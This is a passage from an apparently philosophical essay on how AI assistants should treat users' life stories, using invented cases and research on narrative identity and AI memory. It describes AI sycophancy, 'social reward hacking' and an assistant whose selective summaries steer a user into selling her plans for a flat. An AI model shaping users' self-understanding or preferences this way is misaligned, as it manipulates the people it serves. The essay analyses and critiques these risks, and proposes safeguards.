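Correction works best for Leo, whose story contradicts dated records. Dan's story is also wrong as he states it, but the right version is harder to identify. "He sticks with people and gives up on courses" and "he finishes what matters to him" fit the facts equally well, but only one supports taking the place.

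An assistant that tries to improve a story like Dan's can also make it so flattering that the user struggles to recognise themselves in it. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), participants read accounts of themselves that an AI had made more positive. One was pleased to see the person they wanted to become, and another valued the emphasis on skills and growth while recognising that the AI sometimes exaggerated. But participants also toned down assertive or overly positive passages to match how they actually felt.

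*Reframe Your Life Story* (2025) instructs a language model to act as a narrative therapist who is "decentered yet influential". The model helps the client separate a problem from their identity and looks for exceptions to the story they tell about it. Dan's six years with his father would be such an exception. This is close to authorship, but the instructions also tell the model to support "a positive identity narrative", which settles in advance what kind of story the client should end up with. That seems fine for someone who came for therapy, but Dan only asked his assistant to send an email.

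Peter's case is hard for the evidence policy because the evidence about him is mostly old. The assistant could hold him to his old values, which is the lock-in that Tomašev and colleagues warn about. Citing the philosopher L. A. Paul, they add that an assistant mostly can't know what it is like to have an experience that transforms a person's values. They suggest that it could partly prevent lock-in by updating its picture of the user quickly. This would help Peter's assistant accept his conversion, but it would also make Mia's assistant readier to accept her partner's opinion of her, because updating quickly doesn't help an assistant tell whether the user or someone else brought about a change.

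Authorship and the evidence policy combine fairly easily because the assistant uses the evidence to choose what to recommend, and authorship leaves the decision to the user. Dan's assistant could advise him to accept the place and still turn it down for him if he insisted. Iris's assistant could suggest the quieter flat without needing to know what it means in her life.

The combination doesn't resolve Leo's case and only partly resolves Mia's. Leo is already the author of his story, and if the assistant follows his instructions, he will lose his pension. The assistant could refuse on the grounds that a man without a pension has fewer chances to change his life later, but it could object to almost any large purchase on the same grounds. In Mia's case, the two parts of the authorship policy conflict. She would probably need her income and her sister to see her life differently, and her present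 instruction is to give up both.

### Stories that belong to someone who isn't autonomous

Mackenzie and Poltera argue that a story can constitute someone's identity even if she isn't autonomous with respect to it. In their view, a person needs a self-narrative to be autonomous, but having one isn't enough. A story can make sense of her experience and guide what she does without giving her much control over her life.

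Mackenzie and Poltera describe two further conditions for autonomy, competence and authenticity, which philosophers interpret in various ways. Competence requires at least that a person can reason, control herself and act on her decisions, and that she isn't deluded. Authenticity requires that her values, desires and beliefs be her own in the sense that she has critically evaluated them. For this condition, Mackenzie and Poltera draw on John Christman's historical test, under which a value is a person's own if she wouldn't reject it or feel alienated from it after reflecting on how she came to hold it. She must also be able to revise any values that she does reject.

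The two conditions separate cases that a deferential assistant would treat alike. If Leo is deluded, he lacks competence in this matter, which is a better reason to hesitate over his pension than the number of options he would lose. Peter probably meets both conditions, since he can describe how he came to his faith and he approves of it. Mia's story fails Christman's test if she would be horrified to realise that all of it came from her partner. It may still be as much a part of who she is as Peter's is of him, since it explains how she spends her days and what she expects of herself.

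But Mia might not be horrified. She might say that her partner was the first person who was honest with her. Christman's test relies on her reaction, and after eight years he has presumably influenced that too. Some philosophers therefore add that an autonomous person needs self-respect, self-esteem and self-trust, and Mackenzie and Poltera agree. Mia would fail this requirement, but Dan might too, and it would be unpleasant if an assistant gave people less say in their own lives because they thought badly of themselves.

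A person can also be autonomous in some kinds of decision but not others. Mackenzie and Poltera use the philosopher Diana Meyers's distinction between autonomy over a single decision, over a connected series of decisions, and over long-term plans for a whole life. When Saks was well, she could manage her academic career and its deadlines, but deciding to marry triggered her psychosis again. An assistant could likewise let Leo choose his holidays and still hesitate over the lawsuit. Dworkin wouldn't allow this, because he treats autonomy as a general capacity to run one's life.

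None of this gives the assistant authority to replace the user's story with a better one. If Mia isn't autonomous with respect to her story, that is a reason for her assistant to slow down and speak to her when her partner isn't there, but it isn't a reason to decide for her how she should live.

### Damaging identities and counterstories

Hilde Lindemann, who earlier published as Hilde Lindemann Nelson, describes an identity in *Counter the Counterstory* (2020) as a web of stories about a person's most important acts, relationships and commitments. Some are the person's own, and others are stories about her that guide how people treat her. By acting on these stories, people hold one another in their identities, and they can do so well or badly.

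Many of these stories come from what Lindemann calls master narratives, the stories that everybody in a society knows. Most are fairly harmless, such as the story that people pay before they leave a restaurant. But others depict a group as inferior and so appear to justify treating its members badly. *Damaged Identities, Narrative Repair* (2001) distinguishes two kinds of damage that can result. People may lose important social goods, such as opportunities, and they may lose their self-respect.

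The second kind is particularly difficult for an assistant. In *Master Narratives, Self-Simulation, and the Healing of the Self*, Bollier (2023) uses Lindemann's term "infiltrated consciousness" for cases in which a harmful master narrative strongly shapes someone's sense of self. His example is a stay-at-home father who is ashamed that he isn't the breadwinner. Bollier thinks this happens partly through imagination. People work out who they are by picturing pasts they might have had and futures they might have, and master narratives make some of these easier to picture and more appealing than others.

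Suppose this father asks his assistant to find him a full-time job. He is sincere, and he is right that he doesn't earn the family's income. An assistant that deferred to his story would help him go back to work. So would one that checked his story against the facts, because the story he has absorbed is wrong about what makes a man worth respecting, and facts about his income can't show that. He may also simply want a job. The assistant could ask him what he would miss about being at home, and whether he would still want the job if nobody knew about it.

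Lindemann also explains that contrary evidence often fails because master narratives allow for exceptions. Someone who meets a person who doesn't fit the narrative can call that person different and go on believing it. Dan could dismiss his six years of nursing in the same way by saying, "That doesn't count, he was my dad." An assistant that relied on correction could give him one example after another without changing his story.

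Her remedy is the counterstory, which people tell to resist a shared narrative that others use to justify oppressing a group. Its aim is to replace part of that narrative with something more accurate. *Damaged Identities*, Perring's review of her book, describes one of its central examples. Some nurses at Cranford Community Hospital were troubled that decisions about care ignored their experience. They began to meet and compare what had happened to them, and made progress towards greater recognition.

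The nurses worked out their story together, but to succeed, a counterstory also needs what Lindemann calls uptake, which means that enough people in the dominant group accept it and change how they treat the other group. An assistant could help a nurse put her experience into words, but it couldn't make the doctors listen. Bollier likewise discusses both new communities and new stories as ways to heal an infiltrated self. Mia probably needs her sister more than she needs a well-written account of her competence.

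Together, these arguments count heavily against simply deferring to the user's story. Mackenzie and Poltera show that a story can be central to someone's identity without having the authority of an autonomous choice, and Lindemann shows how it may have become central. An assistant that always acted on Mia's story would help, every day, to hold her in an identity that her partner made for her.

Still, Lindemann's account gives the assistant limited guidance. Counterstories resist narratives about groups, but Mia's story is mostly a false story about a particular individual, a kind Lindemann sets aside in the 2020 paper. The assistant would also have to judge which narratives are oppressive. Peter's bandmates may sincerely believe that his religious community has taught him to despise himself, and they would call their own version of his life the counterstory. If the assistant agreed with them,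 it would do to Peter roughly what Mia's partner did to her.

### In defence of deference

The usual argument for deferring to people about themselves is first-person authority, the idea that each person is normally in the best position to say what she thinks, feels and wants. Outsiders can be badly wrong, as Saks's hospital records were. The user also has to live with the result. Even if an assistant predicted somewhat better than Dan whether he would finish the course, Dan would be the one working night shifts on the wards.

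But people don't always trust their own account over a machine's. In the study of inferred values, 5 of 20 participants preferred the AI's chart of their values to a chart of their own answers. The AI may have noticed something they had missed, or they may have been impressed by how certain its chart looked. Their preference doesn't show which chart was more accurate. *AI and My Values* (2026), which appears to describe the same interviews, reports that participants revised their understanding of themselves after reading the AI's explanations. It also criticises the assumption that people have a stable self for an AI to discover, because the conversation may help construct that self. If so, an assistant that tries only to correct a user's story may also change the user, which is another reason for it to hold back.

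An assistant that defers to its user's story also needs less information about her. To correct Mia's story or weigh it as evidence, the assistant would have to keep its own file on her habits, her past and other people's opinions of her. *AI and My Values* found that 85% of participants were concerned about companies building profiles of their values. A user might reasonably prefer an assistant that has only the information she chooses to give it.

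The other main argument concerns paternalism, or interfering with someone for her own good. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems should support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, but it recognises the danger that such a system could rest on hidden beliefs about the good life, push people towards a narrow set of values and present this as kindness. The danger seems greater with an assistant than with a meddling relative, because one company's idea of a healthy life story could reach millions of people.

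Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish consented guidance, in which users authorise a system to help them act in line with their higher-order goals, from imposition, in which somebody else sets or enforces those goals. On a good day, Dan could tell his assistant to argue with him whenever he runs himself down. The assistant could then challenge his story without being paternalistic, although if he later told it to stop, it would face a small version of Nora's problem. Consent helps less with Mia, because her partner could get her to withdraw it.

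These arguments mostly support leaving the decision to the user, but they don't support treating her story as the target. An assistant can accept that Mia has the last word on her life and still tell her that it is uneasy about blocking her sister. Deferring to her would still involve the assistant in her life, since it would be the one moving her salary. Authorship keeps most of what is good in deference, while letting the assistant use evidence when it gives advice and correct factual errors when a decision depends on them. Authorship also needs a separate rule for signs of coercion or delusion, where following an instruction could leave the user unable to give a different one later.

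### Whether anyone aligns AI to a life story

No published proposal appears to make a person's life story the target of alignment. Several have related targets, such as values, flourishing or the way a person develops.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes that every AI should meet the standards appropriate to its role, and that everyone with a stake should help to set them. Its ideal of a good assistant is one case of this proposal. According to the paper, common training methods already work somewhat like this, because the people who rate a model's answers mostly judge whether each answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, rather than which one they would want as users. A good assistant should therefore understand its user's life story, but not try to maximise it.

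The paper's ideal is closest to a mixture of the authorship and evidence policies, since it leaves the person free to change but lets her values take priority over an immediate request. The paper also raises a problem much like Mia's, that people's preferences can adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings. It doesn't claim to have solved this problem, and notes that legitimate changes in values are hard to separate from illegitimate ones.

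*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) takes up that difficulty. It argues that preferences leave out too much, since someone who puts her career before her relationships looks the same whether she is ambitious or under pressure. Plain text has a different weakness, because after an AI has discussed a person's values with her at length, it is hard to separate what she would have said unprompted from suggestions she merely accepted. The paper doesn't discuss life stories, but a story told to a chatbot over ten years would have the same weakness.

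They instead propose "thick models of value", which represent values with more structure. Klingefjord and colleagues developed one version, in which a value is something a person pays attention to when making a meaningful choice. In their interviews about how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion, some people first said that the Bible forbids it. After reflection, they said it was important that she could consult trusted mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone would become wiser by moving from one value to another in a given situation. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

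A similar interview might help Peter's assistant. Edelman and colleagues discuss a theory in which a new value improves on an old one if it addresses an error or omission in it. Peter might say that music taught him discipline but left him indifferent to other people, and that his faith has changed this. His explanation would be a short story about how he changed, so narrative may help show whether a person endorses a change in their values. But Mia could give an equally good explanation by saying that listening to her partner has cured her of vanity. Edelman and colleagues want assistants to protect a "self-authored life", but they still aim at values. They also describe thick models as mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

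Laukkonen and colleagues use similar language. They want flourishing to be "user-authored", meaning that people and communities decide what the system should aim for. Someone could choose her life story as the aim, but the proposal doesn't favour that choice.

Other work focuses on how values change over time. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) argues that AI systems should track people's values over the long term, on the grounds that people often compromise in the short term and later return to what they care about. That assumption would suit Dan but not Peter. *AI and My Values* recommends treating values as trajectories. It suggests that an assistant ask what has changed since last week and show people their stated values beside the inferred ones, with links to the relevant conversations. The links seem especially useful because they would let Mia see when she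 began to describe herself as hopeless with money.

*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) proposes a design that comes close to giving users authorship of their own stories. AI systems would organise what they remember around the user's own projects, such as a change of career, and let the user view, restructure and delete those memories. The paper hypothesises that people will feel less vulnerable if they believe the memory serves their own goals and identity. However, a person could feel safe with an assistant that was narrowing her story without her noticing.

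Researchers in human-computer interaction study life stories directly. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of the field, finds six ways in which researchers in the field understand the self and classes 30 works under narrative identity. In one example, about an application essay, an AI might connect the applicant's past experiences into a career story they don't recognise. The review examines how AI affects such stories, not whether an AI should take its goals from them.

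The closest proposal to a narrative target is *Significant Other AI* (Park, 2025), which describes a companion for people who lack a close partner, relative or mentor. Its "Narrative Engine" would group memories into chapters, look for turning points and unresolved conflicts, and try to identify the story the person is telling and any gaps in it. A separate module would watch for dependency and refer the user to human help when necessary. The design is conceptual and is meant to give people emotional support and a more stable identity.

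Park wants the system to be a "co-author of meaning", which goes further than any of the four policies. It would identify points where a new interpretation could promote growth instead of stagnation. Dan might benefit from that. With Peter, the system would first have to decide whether leaving music for his faith was growth, and its answer would affect how it helped him tell the rest of his life story.

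## How an AI co-author could take over the story

Park's companion would deliberately help write its user's life story. An ordinary assistant may do so by accident, as nearly everyone who knows a person well does. To co-author a life story is to contribute to how another person selects, links and interprets the events of their life. The parent in Fivush's example co-authors her daughter's past when she turns "strawberries" into a small story about sharing. A husband does it when he tells guests how he met his wife and leaves out the month when she wouldn't answer his calls. A therapist may do it by asking whether a client's arguments with her boss remind her of anyone.

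The philosopher Muriel Leuenberger, in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, describes how other people shape our view of ourselves. If people laugh at your jokes, you may consider yourself funny, and if they call you stubborn, you may come to believe it. Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025), in *The Intercepted Self*, make the stronger claim that people become who they are through parents, friends, partners and colleagues, so there is no finished self underneath for others to distort. If every such influence counted as a takeover, everyone's story would have been taken over many times.

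### Influence and capture

A co-author has captured a person's story when it largely determines the story and the person can no longer readily notice or undo that influence. Suppose a therapist suggests to a man that he has spent his life trying to impress his dead father, and the idea changes how he sees everything he has done. The therapist hasn't captured his story, because the man knows where the idea came from, can discuss it with his sister, and can drop it if it stops making sense. An assistant that convinced a woman, without her noticing, that she prefers aisle seats wouldn't have captured her story either, because so little of it depends on where she sits.

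Most of what Mia believes about her own competence came from her partner, so she is much closer to capture. Noticing this might not free her. People can know that a parent made them feel stupid and still feel stupid, so someone can presumably be captured and aware of it.

The definition of capture awkwardly includes small children, because parents largely determine a three-year-old's story and she can neither notice this nor undo it. It seems better to accept this as a temporary and mostly harmless case than to invent an exception, since children grow up, meet other people and start to argue. A captured story might also be accurate, and its owner might be happy with it, but she could no longer change it if it turned out to be neither accurate nor good for her.

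### How an assistant differs from a spouse

*The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) explains that most of what is called memory in AI systems consists of notes stored outside the model, which the software adds to the prompt when they look relevant. The wording of a note doesn't change over time as a person's recollection does, but the system has no lasting record of which notes matter most. In one of Natangelo's examples, the system stores a user's food allergy but doesn't bring it up when they plan meals four sessions later. An assistant could therefore repeat word for word something a user said in a bad mood months earlier, without the reason the user gave for it.

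Assistants also tend to agree with people. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, describe sycophancy, excessive flattery or agreement, as a by-product of training AI systems to win their users' approval. An assistant could take over a story even by agreeing. Ruth has two stories about her book, and an agreeable assistant will back whichever one she is telling. If she mostly talks to it on bad evenings, it will mostly back the version she tells then. Leuenberger adds that AI companions, chatbots that offer friendship or romance, don't respond to cruelty with enough anger or resistance, so a user may conclude that the cruelty was acceptable.

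A weekly therapist spends about fifty hours a year with a client, while an assistant can easily spend several hundred. Friends eventually get tired of hearing the same story and say so, which is useful. Frequency alone may not matter much, though. In *Are You in Danger of Becoming a Robot?* (Nautilus, 2026), the marketing researcher Inci Toral-Manson contrasts someone who asks a chatbot 20 questions a day about train times with someone who tells it every night how her day went. Toral-Manson expects only the second person's sense of herself to be at much risk.

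Leuenberger notes that a companion knows only what its user chooses to share. It can't watch how she behaves or ask her friends about her, so it can't easily correct her self-deception. An assistant with access to a whole device is less limited. Schiller and colleagues describe Apple's plans for a version of Siri that draws on the user's screen, emails, messages, calendar and location. Ruth's assistant might know from her emails that she turned down a dinner invitation, but it still wouldn't know what her former fiancé thought was happening when she left him. Wider access also gives an assistant more true statements to choose from, but doesn't guarantee that it will choose more fairly.

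Finally, the company that provides an assistant has its own interests. Luka upset many users of its companion app Replika when updates changed the chatbot's personality, and Leuenberger counts dependence on such a company among the risks to a user's identity. Human co-authors have interests too, and those of Mia's partner are worse than most companies'. But he can affect only the people around him, whereas a company that adjusts its software to keep people talking may affect how millions of users understand their year. Kirk and colleagues describe one form of this danger, "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social and emotional cues to shape what a user wants and perceives, in ways that bring it longer conversations or better ratings but harm the user's long-term well-being. They think it may be most worrying when neither the system nor the user intends it.

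People aren't always better co-authors than an AI. In her journal article *Who Am I When You're a Bot?* (2026), Leuenberger credits AI companions with encouraging self-reflection and letting people safely explore who they might be. In her summary of the article, she compares these conversations to keeping a diary and says they can help uncover inconsistencies and self-deception. An assistant might well point out a contradiction that Ruth's friends are too polite to mention.

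### A year of true summaries

Suppose in January Ruth still hasn't decided between the flat and a year of leave for the book. Most days she thinks the book is her life's work, but some days she suspects she has used it to avoid a settled life. She talks to her assistant several evenings a week.

The software can't fit every conversation into each prompt, so it selects what looks useful for later. Ruth tends to open the assistant when the writing is going badly, because when it is going well she is writing. The material is therefore lopsided before any selection takes place. The software then summarises what it has selected. In this invented year, the notes in the third column are the ones it keeps:

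| | What happened | Note the assistant kept | Another true note |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Ruth wrote 9,000 words in six days and complained about the book on two evenings | Worked on the book on only 6 of 28 days and twice said she dreaded it | Wrote 9,000 words |
| April | She cancelled a viewing after learning that the flat was above a nightclub, and wrote all weekend | Cancelled a flat viewing and spent the weekend on the book | Ruled out a noisy flat |
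| June | She reread the manuscript, cried, and rewrote the ending | Was in tears over the manuscript | Rewrote the ending |
| September | A former colleague offered her a permanent job, and she asked to do it part-time so she could write, but he refused | Didn't take a permanent job | Tried to arrange a job around the book |

Ruth could check every note the assistant kept and find nothing to correct. Those notes meet Schechtman's reality constraint, and so do the notes in the last column.

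After June, the software groups the notes under a theme, "Stepping back from commitment". This is a heading, not a statement, so it can't be false. It also seems to fit the two jobs Ruth turned down years ago and her broken engagement. The heading affects what the software selects next, because a job she didn't take now looks like part of a pattern, while her attempt to arrange the job around the book looks like a detail.

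The assistant then repeats the theme, which is included in the prompt for later conversations. When Ruth mentions that she is tired of her editor, the assistant asks whether she might be stepping back again. By October she uses the phrase herself. The next summary includes "Ruth describes herself as stepping back from commitment", which is now accurate. Anyone who read the notes would find the theme in her own words. Edelman and colleagues warned of much the same problem, that people's unprompted views are hard to separate from suggestions they merely accepted.

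In December Ruth asks what to do with the savings. The assistant recommends the flat and reminds her that she has said she wants to stop stepping back. Kirk and colleagues cite studies in which people were more inclined to take advice from those they felt emotionally connected to, and Ruth has talked to this assistant all year. She buys the flat and puts the manuscript in a box. If Velleman is right that people act in ways that make sense to them in light of their stories, buying the flat is what she would do once she saw herself as someone who had always backed away and had finally decided not to. The January note, "No work on the book for six weeks", is also true, and it makes the theme look even better supported.

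With the notes in the last column, the theme might have been "Making room for the book", and the assistant would probably have recommended the leave.

The assistant may have been right about Ruth, who already half believed that she was avoiding a settled life. Whether it captured her story depends on how far she can find out what happened and return to her earlier view. Suppose she wrote a page in January about why the book mattered to her. If she reads it a year later and recognises herself, the assistant has influenced her, but she can still change her mind. If the page reads like a stranger's excuses, and the only other records she consults are the assistant's summaries, it seems fair to say that the assistant has captured her story.

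The middle of this process already happens. In *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself* (Blashki, 2026), an Australian doctor describes ChatGPT's summary of his year after 909 conversations. It contained three themes he hadn't asked for: AI software for family doctors, his work on planetary health, and creative projects with his family. He thought the summary was accurate, but it bothered him that he had accepted it "without question", as if it were a considered verdict. This is one man's account, and ChatGPT hadn't taken over his story, since he noticed his reaction and wrote an article about it. But he accepted themes he hadn't requested without checking them, and Ruth's year needs little more than that to begin.

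### Fewer ways to tell a life

A theoretical paper by Selcen Ozturkcan, Toral-Manson and colleagues (*AI & Society*, 2026) describes a similar process among people who deal with customer-service robots and chatbots. They call the result "robotoid humanness". Bai (2026), in *I robot diventano più umani e noi più robotici*, summarises its three stages. First, a person enters an artificial social relationship that demands real involvement. The system then reduces her identity to a statistical profile and presents it to her as personal recognition, so that the profile replaces a narrative understanding of herself. Finally, she adapts how she presents herself to what the system can analyse and reward, and matches it more closely with each repetition.

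The argument depends on the claim that other people disagree about who someone is, whereas algorithmic feedback is "engineered to converge", a phrase Nautilus quotes from the paper. Ruth's sister, her editor and her former fiancé would give three different accounts of her last sixteen years. Even if the single account she gets from the assistant several evenings a week is a good one, she may gradually lose the others.

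According to Nautilus, the paper names three conditions that would speed this up. First, systems that anticipate what people want push them towards a future that continues their past. Second, people who let AI write their emails, applications and dating profiles create a gap between their public and private selves. Third, affirmation on demand passes for a two-way relationship.

How much of this happens is unknown. The research is entirely theoretical and involved no tests on people, as Nield (2026) explains in *Interacting With AI Might Make You Act 'More Robot-Like', Researchers Warn*, although the University of Birmingham's press release, *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots*, says it "has found" effects on how consumers see themselves. The early signs that Toral-Manson offers are weak. People do change how they speak to a voice assistant, and they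 write job applications to suit screening software, but they can adapt in these ways without coming to see themselves differently. The contrast between the two kinds of feedback is also overstated, since everything Mia hears about herself at home converges as well. Ozturkcan and colleagues propose suitable experiments to measure whether people become clearer, more consistent and more predictable over repeated conversations with AI.

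Schiller and colleagues describe two ways a personal AI might affect a changing self. In the first, which they call the "essentialist self 2.0", the system keeps serving a person's existing preferences until she finds it harder to realise that she wants something different. In the second, the system learns to exploit the fact that people change and keeps adapting to hold her attention. The first would keep Ruth under the heading "Stepping back" for years, and the second would find her a new heading whenever she got bored with the old one. Schiller and colleagues suspect that a mixture might be the most effective commercially. They offer no evidence about which is more likely, but the distinction is useful because the remedies differ. An assistant that quickly updated its picture of Ruth would avoid the first danger but might create the second.

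### What an assistant keeps and what its user can see

Natangelo's description of AI memory is fairly encouraging for anyone who wants to undo an assistant's influence. If the memory consists of written notes, a user could in principle read, correct and delete them, which she can't do with her husband's memories. But Ruth would need to see at least the stored notes, the themes the software built from them, a list of what went into the prompt for a particular answer, and the original conversations. A settings page that showed only the notes wouldn't show the heading above them. To find out that she wrote 9,000 words in February, she would have to go back to the conversations or the manuscript.

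Deleting a note may not be enough either. If the software has already used it in a summary, the summary could still carry its effect.

Many users may not realise that the notes exist. Blashki reports that memory across conversations is on by default in a number of systems. He once asked an assistant about a child's rash, and it asked whether the child was one of his patients or one of his grandchildren. He was taken aback that it remembered he had grandchildren. No harm came of this, but he found out only because the assistant mentioned them. Users might never discover a theme this way if it only affects which flat the assistant recommends.

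### Why Ruth's approval proves little

Suppose a friend asks Ruth in December whether she minds what the assistant has done, and Ruth replies that it has helped her to see herself clearly. On the narrative self-constitution view, her answer doesn't settle the matter as it normally would, because her story makes her who she is and the assistant helped to write it. The woman who approves is therefore partly the assistant's work. She will approve if the assistant gave her a real insight, but she will probably also approve if it took over her story, so her friend can't tell from her answer which happened.

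Bob's case in Carroll and colleagues' paper has the same structure, since he scores the conspiracy theories highly only after the system has converted him. Kirk and colleagues explain that the problem is worse when a person feels she has a relationship with an AI, because the relationship shapes both what she wants and how she judges whether the AI is providing it. They propose "socioaffective alignment", which means aligning an AI with a person's goals while accounting for how she and the AI influence each other. This describes what Ruth needs well, but it doesn't tell her assistant which influences are acceptable. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that legitimate changes in preference are hard to tell from undue influence. Schiller and colleagues also ask whether an assistant should preserve preferences or encourage legitimate changes to them, but they leave open what would make a change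 legitimate.

Disapproval is more informative than approval. If Ruth learned how the software had chosen its notes and was furious, that would count heavily against the change, because she would tend to defend the change if the software had taken over her story. An assistant should therefore take her complaints about its influence more seriously than her thanks.

The circularity is worst if the story constitutes the person. If Altshuler is right that narrative mainly expresses who someone already is, then the assistant has influenced Ruth but not remade her, and her approval should count for more. On Schechtman's later view, Ruth is the same basic person throughout the year, so there is someone whom capture would wrong, but this doesn't show whether capture has happened.

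Connectedness weighting avoids the circle because it doesn't depend on anyone's approval, but it would barely reflect how Ruth changed over the year. In January she usually saw the book as her life's work, and by December she has put it in a box. But she still has nearly all the memories, tastes and character traits she had in January, so her connectedness to her earlier self is close to 1.

### Looking for a test outside the story

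One possible test is to compare the story with an earlier version. Ruth's page from January is useful for this because she wrote it before the assistant had supplied any themes. But if the earlier version overruled what a person thinks now, nobody could learn anything from an AI, and Peter's assistant would have to hold him to jazz. The earlier story may also be worse. Mia has been living with her partner's version for eight years, so any baseline she wrote today would contain it. Comparing versions can show that something changed, but someone still has to ask why it did.

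Checking the facts is a better way to find flaws in the assistant's method than to choose between stories. Both of Ruth's stories fit her history, so no record will show which is right. But the record does show that the notes left out her most productive week and her attempt to combine a job with writing. A selection of facts can be unfair even when each fact is correct, and someone can check for this without first deciding what the book means.

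Other people's accounts help because, as Ozturkcan and colleagues point out, people disagree. Ruth's editor, who watched her rewrite the book four times, might laugh at the idea that she backs away from commitment. But friends have interests of their own, and they may have learned the story from Ruth. If she has spent the autumn telling everyone that she steps back from things, her sister is partly repeating the assistant's account when she agrees in December. So it would be better to ask people what they remember than whether they agree, and to ask someone who knew Ruth before she started telling this story.

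The remaining kind of test sets conditions on how the change came about. Christman's historical test is one example, but it depends on whether Ruth would reject the change after reflecting on its history, and the assistant may have influenced how she reflects. Other conditions don't depend on her reaction. Did she know which themes came from the assistant? Could she see what the summaries left out? Did she hear another plausible account before she made an expensive decision? Could she have switched the assistant off without losing something she depended on? Did the provider gain anything from the new story? Someone else could answer most of these questions from the records.

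One objection is that hardly any important change in a human life would meet the conditions. People fall in love or lose their faith without seeing what was left out, and they often lose a lot if they try to go back. Schiller and colleagues would add that there is no uninfluenced self to use as a standard. The best reply is that the conditions apply to the assistant's conduct, not to Ruth's. A change that fails them may still be hers and good for her. But the assistant could have met the conditions fairly easily, since its software kept the notes and supplied the themes, and nobody could ask the same of a new lover.

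A harder objection to answer is that the conditions express a view about how people ought to change that doesn't come from Ruth's story. Someone who thought her story was the only standard would have no reason to accept them. Schechtman doesn't hold that view, because her constraints already bring in facts and other people, but she proposed them to say what makes someone a person, not to regulate co-authors. Conditions on process still seem the most promising of the four tests, and old versions, facts and other people can supply evidence about whether an assistant has met them. The conditions also make approval informative again, because if Ruth has seen the missing facts, knows where the phrase "stepping back" came from, and still finds that it describes her, her assistant has a much better reason to believe her.

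### Safeguards and their limits

The most basic safeguard is memory that Ruth can inspect and reverse. She should be able to open her notes, see the conversation behind each one, and restore last January's version. This would help her notice changes more than undo their effects. Restoring the notes would change what the assistant works from, but Ruth would still remember what it had told her, and she would already own the flat, so the safeguard would help her most before a large decision.

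Labeling AI-supplied themes would stop the software from later presenting them as Ruth's own discoveries. A label might read "This theme first appeared in the assistant's summary of 30 June". But the assistant can also influence the story through its questions, what it remembers to ask about, and what it never mentions, and those are much harder to label. Ruth might also reject a theme because of its label, which would be a mistake, since something an assistant noticed first can still be true of her.

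Rival tellings are a more demanding safeguard. Before advising Ruth on the savings, the assistant would give her the best case for each of her two stories, drawn from the same records and including the facts that fit badly. This would probably have helped her more than any other safeguard, because the harm in her year came from losing one of those stories. But the assistant would still be writing both accounts, and both could leave out the same facts. Nobody would want this every evening, and a monthly case against his faith would reasonably annoy Peter, so it makes sense to keep rival tellings for decisions that are hard to reverse or for when the user asks.

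Leuenberger recommends adjustable levels of agreeableness. A less agreeable assistant might have told Ruth in February that 9,000 words was a good month. But an assistant also influences her when it disagrees. If its agreeableness were set low enough, it could insist that she was stepping back whenever she denied it. The people who most enjoy agreement are presumably the least likely to turn it down, so the default setting may matter more than the range. Separating warmth from agreement would be sensible, because Ruth may want kindness at midnight without wanting the assistant to endorse everything she says.

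*Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality*, which draws on a survey of 344 users of the role-play service Character.AI, proposes prompts that encourage users to reflect, repeated requests for consent, and greater openness about how the interaction works. Kirk and colleagues also want mechanisms that flag problematic patterns before they develop and help people recognise dynamics they wouldn't endorse if they were aware of them. Reflection prompts would be easy to add, but if the assistant asks Ruth why she steps back from commitment, it repeats the theme. It would have to ask without using its own vocabulary, for instance "What would you tell an old friend about this year?"

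All of these safeguards leave the provider in charge of the software. A company whose revenue depends on long conversations would decide how visible the notes are and how much the AI agrees with the user by default. Someone outside the company should therefore be able to check whether the safeguards work, and users need to be able to leave with their records.

### An audit of twenty themes

An audit could help a user find out how much of her story came from her assistant. In January, before the assistant has stored anything, Ruth writes down the main themes of her life. Someone else keeps the list. A year later she writes a new one without looking at the old list or at the assistant's notes, and then compares the two. With invented numbers, the result might be:

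| | Themes |
|---|---|
| On the new list | 20 |
| Matching the January list | 12 |
| New since January | 8 |
| New, and voiced first by Ruth | 2 |
| New, and voiced first by the assistant | 6 |
| Voiced first by the assistant, but Ruth can support them from her own memories | 2 |
| Left to question | 4 |

To support a theme, Ruth has to recall particular events that show it, without using the summaries. "I'm happier when I work in the mornings" might pass easily, because she remembers the mornings. If she can say only that "I step back from commitment" sounds right, that theme goes among the four.

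The four themes make up a fifth of her current list and half of what is new. Neither fraction measures how far the AI has taken over her story, because which themes they are matters more than how many. One may be about coffee, while another may have determined what she did with her savings. Memories are also an imperfect check, since a year of conversations could have affected which mornings she recalls. A diary or an old letter would be stronger evidence.

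This audit also counts only what the assistant may have added. Suppose the January list had 15 themes. Twelve remain, so three are missing, and one of those might be "I owe it to myself to finish the book". For Ruth, losing that theme would be more serious than any of the additions, so the missing themes need the same questions as the four doubtful ones.

Ruth's themes would change somewhat even without an AI. If she wrote two lists a week apart, they might differ by several themes because she was in a different mood, and a year of ordinary life would change more. Researchers could estimate this background change by comparing people who use an assistant with people who keep a diary. They would also need to decide who judges whether two themes match. The assistant shouldn't, because it would be judging its own work, and Ruth might favor the themes she now believes.

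There appears to be no validated threshold for how many AI-supplied themes amount to capture, or for how many a person should be able to support from memory. Until there is one, an audit is more useful for deciding what to ask than for passing or failing an assistant. Ruth should start with any doubtful theme that the assistant used in its advice about the flat, ideally before she signs the contract.

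## Experiments on retelling, memory and AI influence

Ruth's year with her assistant is invented, but researchers can test each step in it. No published experiment appears to follow anyone through all the steps. Several experiments test a single step, usually within an hour or over a week or two.

### From a passing remark to a stored trait

In the first step, the software turns passing complaints into notes, before anything has influenced Ruth. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested this step on five language models. Each model chatted with a user about an everyday task, such as organising a garage or planning a dinner menu, and then wrote its own notes. In one version of the chat the user made a passing remark, and the researchers checked whether the notes mentioned anxiety, numbers or forms. Three models' notes did so every time, and the other two models' did so 99% and 78% of the time. Without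 the remark, the figure was at most 5%.

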